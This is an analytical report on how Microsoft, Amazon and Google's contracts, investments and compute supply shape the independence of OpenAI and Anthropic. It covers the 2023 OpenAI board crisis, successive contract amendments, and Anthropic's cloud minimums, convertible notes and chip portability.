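On Friday 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive without consulting Microsoft. Murati, by then chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, told Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The board was formally as independent as any charter could make it, but it proved unable to withstand the consequences of a decision its backer opposed.

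By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and whoever followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares. On Sunday night he announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Scott had already written that a "whole horde" of employees was threatening to resign. Altman returned on Tuesday, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

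Microsoft also had a say in who joined that board. In text messages with Altman, Nadella and Scott rejected some candidates and recommended others. The names emerged at the trial. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. Smith called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway, which gives Nadella's account some support. GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "closer to a shadow veto". Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

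GeekWire's account of the documents includes no threat to cut off compute. Microsoft's power that weekend came from its offer to employ the staff and from its licence, which would have let it carry on with the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. Nadella advertised the licence during the crisis, telling a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". According to The American Bazaar, he defended the remark in court as an attempt to reassure customers.

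A second backer might not have helped the directors. Employees who were ready to leave would have had two rich companies to choose from. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for Microsoft would have been for them to go to the competition, so rivalry gave him a reason to move faster. Competition between backers would protect a laboratory from a supplier that raised its prices, but here it strengthened the staff and the chief executive against their own board. Anthropic's trustees, who elect most of its directors, could face the same difficulty if they dismissed a popular chief executive.

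### Three changes to the contract

Microsoft's contractual hold on OpenAI loosened in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Several terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and to the API, the channel through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Term | From January 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
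|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI may use any supplier | OpenAI may use any supplier |
| Models sold through the API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but OpenAI's board could cut off future models by declaring AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and running to 2032 in any case | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
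| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | OpenAI's payments continue until a panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

The January change replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). When OpenAI wanted more compute, Microsoft had the first chance to supply it, and OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure. On the same day, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle announced Stargate, a very large programme of data centres in the United States.

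A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it still protects the existing supplier. A rival has to spend money preparing an offer, knowing that Microsoft can take the attractive contracts and leave the others. Some rivals may therefore not bid, which leaves OpenAI with worse alternatives even though the contract permits them. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever used the right to keep a contract from a competitor. OpenAI did begin buying from others, including Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*.

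### The dispute over restructuring and Windsurf

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would replace its capped-profit structure with a more conventional corporate structure. This was a change of structure, so Microsoft's veto from 2019 applied. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said in a deposition that his company had "zero voting rights", but he confirmed that its approval rights covered the conversion. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on the conversion closing by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could also have cost OpenAI that money by withholding its consent.

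The two companies then had to decide how much of the new company Microsoft should own. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. Microsoft had a claim to a limited sum, so a lower valuation would give it a larger share. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft 32.5 percent, which fell to about 27 percent once newer investors received their shares.

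The public learned about the tension mostly from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft before regulators of anticompetitive behaviour. OpenAI made no such accusation publicly. A report that someone discussed a threat is weaker evidence than Wetter's sworn testimony about the terms of a contract.

Press reports also described a dispute over Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools that OpenAI had agreed to buy for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence gave it access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI reportedly did not want that access to extend to Windsurf's technology because Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot. The purchase collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and another start-up bought what remained. If the reports are right, Microsoft's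 existing rights to OpenAI's technology made the purchase less attractive without Microsoft having to forbid it. But the collapse may have had other causes, and no public document establishes that the licence was responsible.

### What each side got in October 2025

Microsoft consented, and the conversion closed on 28 October 2025. Under terms that Microsoft (2025) published the same day, it received shares worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested, and the old limits on its returns ended. The new terms also removed a serious risk to Microsoft. Previously, OpenAI's board could have cut it off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. From October an independent panel had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's licence to models and products would run to 2032 whatever the panel decided.

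This licence covers the design of the models, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and adapting them, which is far more than the right to resell a finished product. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods was due to end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI. OpenAI kept its consumer hardware out of the licence. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it soon agreed to invest in Anthropic.

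OpenAI got the conversion, access to SoftBank's money and an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than the roughly $231 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google together. OpenAI had reason to buy a great deal of compute from Microsoft anyway, so not all of that sum was a concession. But the commitment made its freedom to take new work to other providers less valuable, because it still had to use Microsoft for so much of its computing.

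The documents establish that Microsoft had a veto, that OpenAI faced a deadline and that Microsoft came away with a great deal, but they don't show what Microsoft would have received without the veto. Microsoft may also have lost little by giving up its right of first refusal, since it would have turned down most of the contracts. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) notes that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would want to finance.

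Six days after the conversion, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. Other suppliers were also joining, including the chipmaker AMD, whose partnership with OpenAI covers six gigawatts of chips, according to OpenAI's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company had relied on one compute provider three years earlier and that its new range of suppliers gave it resilience.

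### Amazon becomes a second backer

Amazon, already a supplier to OpenAI, also became a backer on 27 February 2026, when it agreed to invest $50 billion in the company, beginning with $15 billion (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing AWS contract and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents. The two companies also agreed to build a service on AWS in which OpenAI's models keep their memory and context from one step of a task to the next.

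The remaining $35 billion from Amazon depends on undisclosed conditions or on OpenAI selling shares to the public before 2029, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, and Amazon no longer has to pay it if the cloud partnership ends. Until Amazon has paid, OpenAI risks losing both chips and capital if it breaks with AWS.

Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host what the contract called stateless APIs, in which a model answers each request without remembering earlier ones. In a joint statement published on the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that any such requests from the new partnership would run on Azure. They added that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue had always included sales made with other clouds. Microsoft would therefore earn money from OpenAI's business with Amazon. The service that OpenAI and Amazon planned was "stateful", so Microsoft's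 exclusive right did not cover it, and the companies said Microsoft was excited about it.

Three weeks later the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon. Its executives reportedly thought that OpenAI's plan to offer Frontier through AWS would violate at least the spirit of the agreement. Tanna (2026), in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The story rests on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Microsoft would sue if its partners breached the contract. Somebody close to Microsoft evidently wanted OpenAI and Amazon to read that threat, but the report does not show that Microsoft had sued.

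The companies settled the matter on 27 April with an amendment that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft both cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

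OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and progress towards AGI no longer affects the payments. A person who knew the terms told CNBC that the share stays at 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). The Information, a technology publication, reported that the payments are capped at $38 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

### Where OpenAI stands in late 2026

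OpenAI has many suppliers but still depends on Microsoft. In a March 2026 document quoted by Newsfilter, OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It also warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to diversify its partners. A spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, and it calls for the same caution as Anthropic's risk factors. OpenAI has since filed confidentially to go public, with a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

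Microsoft has received more money from OpenAI since OpenAI gained the right to go elsewhere. According to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. In the next three months alone, the revenue was $10 billion. This was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft would therefore lose a lot by driving OpenAI away. Judging by the bills, OpenAI has yet to use much of the freedom it paid for. The bills are an imperfect guide, because they combine rent for computers with revenue-share payments, which rise with OpenAI's sales wherever it runs its models.

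### How far the comparison holds

Having a single backer did not stop OpenAI from becoming a leading laboratory. Its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and for most of that time Microsoft was its exclusive supplier or had the right of first refusal. Exclusivity may have helped, since Microsoft might not have built supercomputers for a customer that could take its next order to Amazon. But OpenAI's growth doesn't show that it was independent. In the same years, it pursued a revenue target linked to Microsoft's money, and its board was unable to uphold its most important decision.

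The events of early 2026 give the mutual-check view its best support in this history. Amazon, a rival with $50 billion to invest, wanted to distribute products that Microsoft believed its contract reserved for itself, and two months later Microsoft had given up exclusivity. Amazon's offer very likely contributed to this. But in return OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's sales, and it accepted new conditions from Amazon. It exchanged one strong dependence for two weaker ones, so it became more independent, but by less than the announcements suggest.

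OpenAI and Anthropic sought backers at different times, which complicates any comparison between them. OpenAI needed a supercomputer in 2019, when its technology had little commercial record and, according to Nadella, no one else was willing to fund it. Anthropic chose Amazon as its main cloud provider in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what such models could earn, and it already had Google as an investor. Anthropic may have two backers because it was in a strong position when it looked for them. The same difficulty applies to the start-ups that Katila and colleagues studied.

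OpenAI's non-profit origins also matter. Microsoft's greatest opportunity in 2025 arose because OpenAI needed to change a structure it had outgrown, and Microsoft had a long-standing right to refuse the change. A laboratory with one backer and a simpler structure would not have faced that veto, but OpenAI would have faced two vetoes if a second backer had negotiated the same right.

The technology licence is probably the largest difference. Amazon and Google can resell Claude, a much narrower right than Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and code. A reseller that falls out with a laboratory loses the product, whereas Microsoft could have kept using the technology it had already received, as Nadella said publicly in 2023. Some of Microsoft's power as OpenAI's only backer therefore came from a licence that a sole backer of Anthropic might never have obtained.

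Comparing OpenAI with its own past avoids some of these problems, since the company kept the same main backer while it added others. Its freedom to choose suppliers clearly increased, but its revenue, fame and need for compute also grew, all within about two years. Any of these three could have improved its terms even without Amazon.

Amazon's arrival also affected Anthropic, because Amazon now has a second leading laboratory to fill its Trainium data centres and a second family of outside models to offer its cloud customers. By Emerson's measure, Amazon therefore depends less on Anthropic than it did before February 2026, so Anthropic has somewhat less power over Amazon.

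## What Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google allow each side to do

Contract terms can matter years after signing. Microsoft had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 because of a right it had negotiated in 2019. Anthropic signed its current cloud contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026. It promised each company a minimum sum, and both agreed to provide further financing if certain conditions were met. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, took most of the terms below from the October filing, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, took the share counts from the final prospectus.

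| Term | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Contract period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Minimum commitment | About $121.3 billion | $110 billion |
| Average per year | About $16.5 billion | $11 billion |
| If Anthropic spends less | It pays the difference | It pays the difference |
| Anthropic's right to leave | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
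| Financing still available | Up to $10 billion, until December 2030 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion |
| Conditions for it | Revenue targets, and terms in certain compute agreements with third parties | Milestones for compute capacity |
| Ownership cap | 14.99 percent, which Google can waive | 12 percent, which Amazon can waive |
| Notes not yet converted | None | Enough for about 1.55 billion shares |

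### What the minimums do to a threat to leave

Anthropic's filing of 26 October put the Google figure at about $114.5 billion, and the amendment of 2 November raised it to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that the companies were amending their March agreement as late as October. Those changes probably explain the increase. The increase is small beside the total, but it suggests that the two sides were still bargaining seven months after they signed. Anthropic's position in each of these later negotiations depends on what Amazon or someone else could offer at the time.

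Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on price, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. Google is only one of the providers, but it designs every TPU, so renting TPUs from another company reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google less than renting Trainium or Nvidia chips would.

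A fixed minimum makes a rival's offer much less useful. In the earlier example, a laboratory paid 70 for a workload worth 100, and a rival's offer of 55, with a switching cost of 10, brought the price down to 65. If the laboratory had instead promised to pay the 70 whether or not it used the capacity, leaving would mean paying 70 to the old supplier, 55 to the new one and 10 to move, a total of 135 for work worth 100. Even if the rival's chips were free, the laboratory would pay 80 to leave and 70 to stay.

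Anthropic has promised both Amazon and Google a minimum amount of business, so neither has much reason to fear that Anthropic will move that business to the other. For that business, the view that having two backers makes Anthropic dependent on both is close to the truth.

This effect applies only to spending up to the minimum, however. If Anthropic planned to spend $15 billion with Amazon in a year when it owed at least $11 billion, it could move $4 billion of work to Google without paying twice. A fast-growing customer may well have that kind of margin, and Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic has even more freedom with new orders, which it can place with whichever backer makes the better offer.

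The size of the margin also depends on when the parties measure a shortfall. If they measure it only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could run less work at Amazon during a dispute and make up the spending later. If they measure it every year, moving work away from Amazon temporarily would be expensive. The published minimums are totals for the whole contract, so either arrangement is possible.

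These payments matter more to Anthropic than to its backers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 4 percent of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 1.5 percent at Amazon. Spread evenly over time, the two minimum commitments total about 40 percent of Anthropic's own revenue at its third-quarter rate. The imbalance is smaller inside Amazon's cloud division. Sean points out that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19 percent of the future business AWS customers had under contract at the end of September. AWS's managers would notice the loss of that business, though Amazon as a whole could absorb it.

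### What happens if a backer withholds chips

According to Zinner, Anthropic can end either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. A better offer elsewhere, a change of plan or a fall in demand is not enough. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is slightly looser, since Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

The breach clause also protects Anthropic, because a backer that stopped supplying it could lose the contract. If Amazon threatened to switch off chips it had already promised unless Anthropic dropped a product, carrying out the threat would very likely be a serious breach. Anthropic could then leave, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. In the worked example, the laboratory would no longer owe its old supplier 70. If the rival had enough spare capacity, the laboratory could pay it 55, spend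 10 on moving and keep a gain of 35, compared with 30 before the dispute.

So the minimums weaken Anthropic's threat to leave, but they don't let either backer cut it off at will. A backer that wants to pressure Anthropic gets more leverage from things it never promised, such as early access to a new chip.

A supplier could also cause trouble too minor to end the contract. Google might finish a data centre three months late, or give its own models the newest machines first, a risk that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. A supplier that breaches the contract and then fixes the breach keeps the customer. For a company whose revenue can grow by nearly half in a quarter, a three-month delay is costly even if the chips eventually arrive. Delay also postpones the supplier's revenue because, as Sean explains, the clouds earn revenue from these commitments only as they build and hand over each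 block of capacity.

### Financing with conditions attached

Google may still provide up to $10 billion in conditional financing. To draw it, Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Zinner reports that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and that it had drawn nothing by the end of June.

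The revenue condition makes Google's money least dependable in a year of weak sales, when Anthropic would most need it. It could also influence Anthropic's plans. At OpenAI in 2022, a revenue goal linked to Microsoft's next investment became the company's most-cited goal. A target just above Anthropic's current sales might push it to delay a safety measure that would slow sales, though a target it passes easily would have little effect.

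Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. According to Rijo, the backers' terms depend partly on how many chips arrive. If Amazon's own deliveries count towards the milestones, a late data centre would leave Anthropic short of chips and cash at the same time, and Amazon would have some control over the timing of both.

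Two such agreements spread the risk, because a slump in sales would endanger Google's money but not necessarily Amazon's, and a construction delay at Amazon would not necessarily affect Google's. The agreements are less useful for playing one backer off against the other. Amazon's steps reward growth in capacity at Amazon, so Anthropic might forfeit some of Amazon's money if it moved its planned expansion to Google.

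The sums also matter less than they did in the spring. Amazon and Google have up to $25 billion left to provide, less than a third of the proceeds of the public offering, which Lichtenberg puts at $81.3 billion. Anthropic could now refuse a demand attached to this money more easily than it could have before the offering.

### Amazon's notes and its right of set-off

Amazon made part of its investment in 2023 and 2024 through interest-free convertible notes with a face value of $6.2 billion. The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). They entitle Amazon to a total of 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83.

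Amazon converted notes into about 293 million shares at the offering. The rest became rollover notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if the ownership cap leaves room. Anthropic has to repay any that remain at maturity, either in cash or, if Amazon prefers, by set-off, in which Amazon subtracts the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

Set-off lets a lender collect without waiting for the borrower to pay or going to court. It would give Amazon an advantage over other creditors if Anthropic ran short of cash, but it is of little use to Amazon in ordinary times. Judging by the average conversion price, about $5 billion of debt remains, and Amazon would give up shares worth about $128 billion to collect it. Anthropic's share price would have to fall by roughly 96 percent before repayment was worth as much as conversion.

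The notes also make Anthropic's accounts look worse than its cash position. Anthropic records them as a debt at their current value, so the debt grows when the company gains value. Cape Fear Advisors reports that this produced a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic paid none of it in cash, and the charge gives Amazon no additional claim.

The notes have a greater effect on Amazon's motives because they convert into a fixed number of shares, so their value moves with Anthropic's share price. Including the notes, Amazon has a claim to 3.48 billion shares, which is 23.6 percent of the company if only the notes convert and about 19 percent if Anthropic also issues all the shares it has set aside for employees and others. Amazon therefore loses between 19 and 24 cents for every dollar of value Anthropic loses, rather than the 15 cents its present shares imply. Google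 holds no notes and loses between 10 and 12 cents under the same two assumptions.

A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $29 billion on paper, more than it would receive from Anthropic in two and a half years of minimum payments. It would cost Google about $15 billion, less than one year of payments. Amazon therefore has considerably more reason than Google to avoid a damaging quarrel, and the two backers are not equally dangerous to Anthropic.

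### How Amazon can hold 14.6 percent under a 12 percent cap

The notes can convert only while Amazon stays within its 12 percent cap, which Amazon chose not to waive for the offering. Amazon still held 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering, probably because the two percentages are based on different share counts.

The 14.6 percent figure is Amazon's 1.94 billion shares divided by the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale. The shares Amazon held before converting any notes at the offering were already about 12.4 percent of that total, so the cap would have prevented it from converting any. Amazon did convert some, so the cap is almost certainly calculated from a larger total number of shares.

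If the conversion took Amazon exactly to its cap, the total used to calculate the cap was about 16.1 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion by including every share that Anthropic's plans and contracts could oblige it to issue, such as those for employees' options and Amazon's own rollover notes. The smaller total probably includes many of these future shares but not all. This is an inference from the numbers, because Cape Fear Advisors' account of the prospectus gives the cap but not the formula.

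After the offering, the banks that managed it used their option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), which slightly reduced Amazon's holding to about 14.5 percent and Google's to about 13.3 percent.

The cap does little to protect Anthropic, because Amazon can waive it, the shares have no votes, and the notes already give Amazon the profit from shares it does not yet own. The cap mainly affects new financing. When Anthropic draws one of the $5 billion steps, Amazon receives shares up to the cap and interest-free notes for the remainder, so while Amazon is at its limit, its money will mostly increase Anthropic's debt.

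Google's purchase agreement had a similar provision. According to EconoTimes, if the November purchase had taken Google over its threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and a rollover note for the rest. Instead, Google received shares for the full $10 billion.

### Moving work between Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips

The rivalry between the backers helps Anthropic only if work that runs on one company's chips can also run on the other's. To move software from Amazon's Trainium chips to Google's TPUs, engineers have to adapt the most demanding parts, then check that the model gives equally good answers at an acceptable speed and cost.

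According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" of Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, meaning that one unit can replace another. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment. The software is supposed to cut costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier.

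Anthropic wrote these descriptions for prospective shareholders, so they warrant some skepticism. But it has a strong commercial reason to make them true, because it rents all four kinds of chip and loses money whenever one kind sits idle while customers wait. The basic claim that Claude can run on several kinds of chip is therefore credible. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic loses when it moves Claude from one kind to another.

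If a workload ran on TPUs at 95 percent of its speed on Trainium, Google's chips would be a good substitute. If it ran at half the speed, Anthropic would need twice as many TPUs, and Amazon could demand a great deal before it made sense for Anthropic to move the workload to Google. The word "fungible" could describe either case. Anthropic could narrow the range of possibilities by publishing which Claude models run on which chips and how much each model costs to serve on them.

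Anthropic can probably change suppliers more easily for serving customers than for training new models. If a model already runs on both Trainium and TPUs, Anthropic can shift customers' requests from one to the other. Training is harder to move because many chips have to work together on the same job for a long time. To change suppliers partway through, engineers would have to transfer the unfinished model, rearrange the work for a different system and check that training continued properly.

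Amazon may have an advantage here. A May 2026 funding announcement published by the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC describes AWS as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner". That description does not establish how much of Anthropic's training runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. But if most of it does, Anthropic would find it harder to leave Amazon than Google, even with software that easily moves customers' requests between clouds.

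Even with good software, Anthropic could replace one supplier's chips only if the other had enough to spare. The same announcement lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google. (The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power.) To replace all of Amazon's share, Google and Broadcom would have to double their agreed supply. If they could spare only one gigawatt, Anthropic could replace about a fifth of the lost capacity.

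Anthropic can put pressure on a backer without leaving it completely. It could move a tenth of its customers' requests from Amazon to Google for a month, or give Google an order that Amazon had expected to win. Portable software makes both moves easier, and neither requires Google to keep a second set of data centres idle. The view that the two backers check each other is therefore more convincing for disputes over prices and new orders than for a complete break, in which Anthropic would lose capacity that nobody could quickly replace.

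### What the redactions hide

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing. Rijo's list of them includes five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but neither backer's cloud contract. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic's summary of the contracts' minimums and the right to leave them.

Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish. American rules allow a company to withhold terms it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. The missing details include the prices of groups of chips, the revenue targets for Google's financing, the amounts of capacity required for Amazon's financing, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

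The rules on disclosing large shareholders leave another gap. A prospectus has separate sections for a company's main shareholders and its dealings with related parties. Cape Fear Advisors observes that Anthropic defines both groups by voting stock, so Amazon and Google are left out of the sections where readers would otherwise expect to find their dealings with the company.

Some of the undisclosed numbers matter for judging Anthropic's independence. If Google's revenue targets are half of Anthropic's current sales, Google is very unlikely to be able to use its right to defer, but if they are only 5 percent below current sales, one bad quarter could allow Google to use it. The prices would help show whether Amazon has offered better terms when Google was competing for the same order. Steady prices would be weaker evidence about the effect of competition, because a rival's offer can make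 it easier for Anthropic to refuse a demand without changing what it pays.

The cloud contracts could matter even more. A promise to train certain models on Trainium would limit Anthropic's ability to move its most important work. A right for Amazon to match Google's offers would discourage Google from bidding, as Microsoft's right of first refusal may have discouraged OpenAI's other suppliers. But if Google guaranteed that Anthropic would get its chips before Google's own Gemini teams, Google would lose much of its power to pressure Anthropic during a shortage.

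## Anthropic's other suppliers and its own cash

Anthropic can now get chips on a large scale from companies other than Amazon and Google. Between November 2025 and October 2026 it signed deals with Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceXAI, which is SpaceX's AI business. It then raised well over $100 billion by selling shares. The new suppliers could give Anthropic a better alternative if it can't agree on terms with Amazon or Google, and the cash could reduce its need for their money.

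| Supplier | Signed | Size | Chips | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia | Contract period from November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Broadcom, with Google | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts | Google's TPU | From 2027 |
| SpaceXAI | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | In full by December 2026, on terms into 2029 |
| AMD | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | AMD | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027 |

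### Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic added Microsoft as a supplier on 18 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's restructuring had left Microsoft freer to work with other laboratories. Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia chips and contract for up to one gigawatt more. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia's engineers would also help tune Claude for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would consider Claude's needs when designing future ones. This work makes it easier for Anthropic to switch cloud providers, because many of them rent out Nvidia chips, while Trainium and the TPU each belong to one backer.

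By November 2026 Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft had grown to a minimum of $44.9 billion, or about $6.7 billion a year. The contract has the same breach clause as the Google and Amazon contracts. It also lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, which may be useful. As Sean points out, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

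### Running short in 2026

The Microsoft contract period began only in November 2026, so most of that capacity probably came too late for the shortage earlier in the year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by 6 April, according to Anthropic (2026). The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year doubled to more than 1,000 in less than two months. Demand for its programming tool Claude Code and for Cowork, another Claude product, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

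Anthropic responded by limiting how much subscribers could use Claude Code in any five hours, and it lowered the limit for individual subscribers at busy times of day. In May it signed its first deal with SpaceX, for more than 300 megawatts of capacity. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on its paid plans, stopped lowering them at peak hours and let software developers send many more requests to its Opus models. A company has commercial reasons to announce good news together, but the timing is fairly strong evidence that a lack of chips had been holding back sales.

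The new capacity did not end the shortage. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about half of it ($5.0 billion) on short-term commitments. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in one quarter. Dina also cites TechCrunch, which linked the fall to deals with smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale.

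That $5.0 billion is evidence that Anthropic's outside option included a great deal of compute beyond its long contracts, at a higher price. If the premium was 50 percent, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, and Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in three months. In the bargaining example, a rival's expensive offer left the price of the existing deal unchanged but reduced the cost of a break from 30 to 5. Short-term compute could similarly reduce the cost of a small dispute for Anthropic, but it would help much less in a large one, because Anthropic was already using this compute to meet ordinary demand.

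### SpaceXAI, a supplier that can leave

The May deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that was available because SpaceXAI had moved the training of its Grok models to a newer site. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its share prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, a clause the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) highlighted when quoting the filing.

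Further deals, the latest in October, raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion. Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once everything has been delivered, which Zinner reports Anthropic expects in December 2026. SpaceXAI supplied Anthropic with nothing before May, but these payments will nearly equal the roughly $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

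The exit terms changed as the sums grew, giving both Anthropic and SpaceXAI a few more months of certainty. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, neither side could give notice until about August, so either could have left by early November. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, notice can come from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

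Anthropic can leave its SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice, so if demand fell, it could stop paying within months, whereas it would owe Amazon money until 2036. But SpaceXAI can use the same clause. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk said that the short term was his company's idea because it might need the compute back, and that it might renew the deal at a higher price or not at all. Amazon and Google cannot withdraw promised chips as easily, because doing so would very likely breach their contracts.

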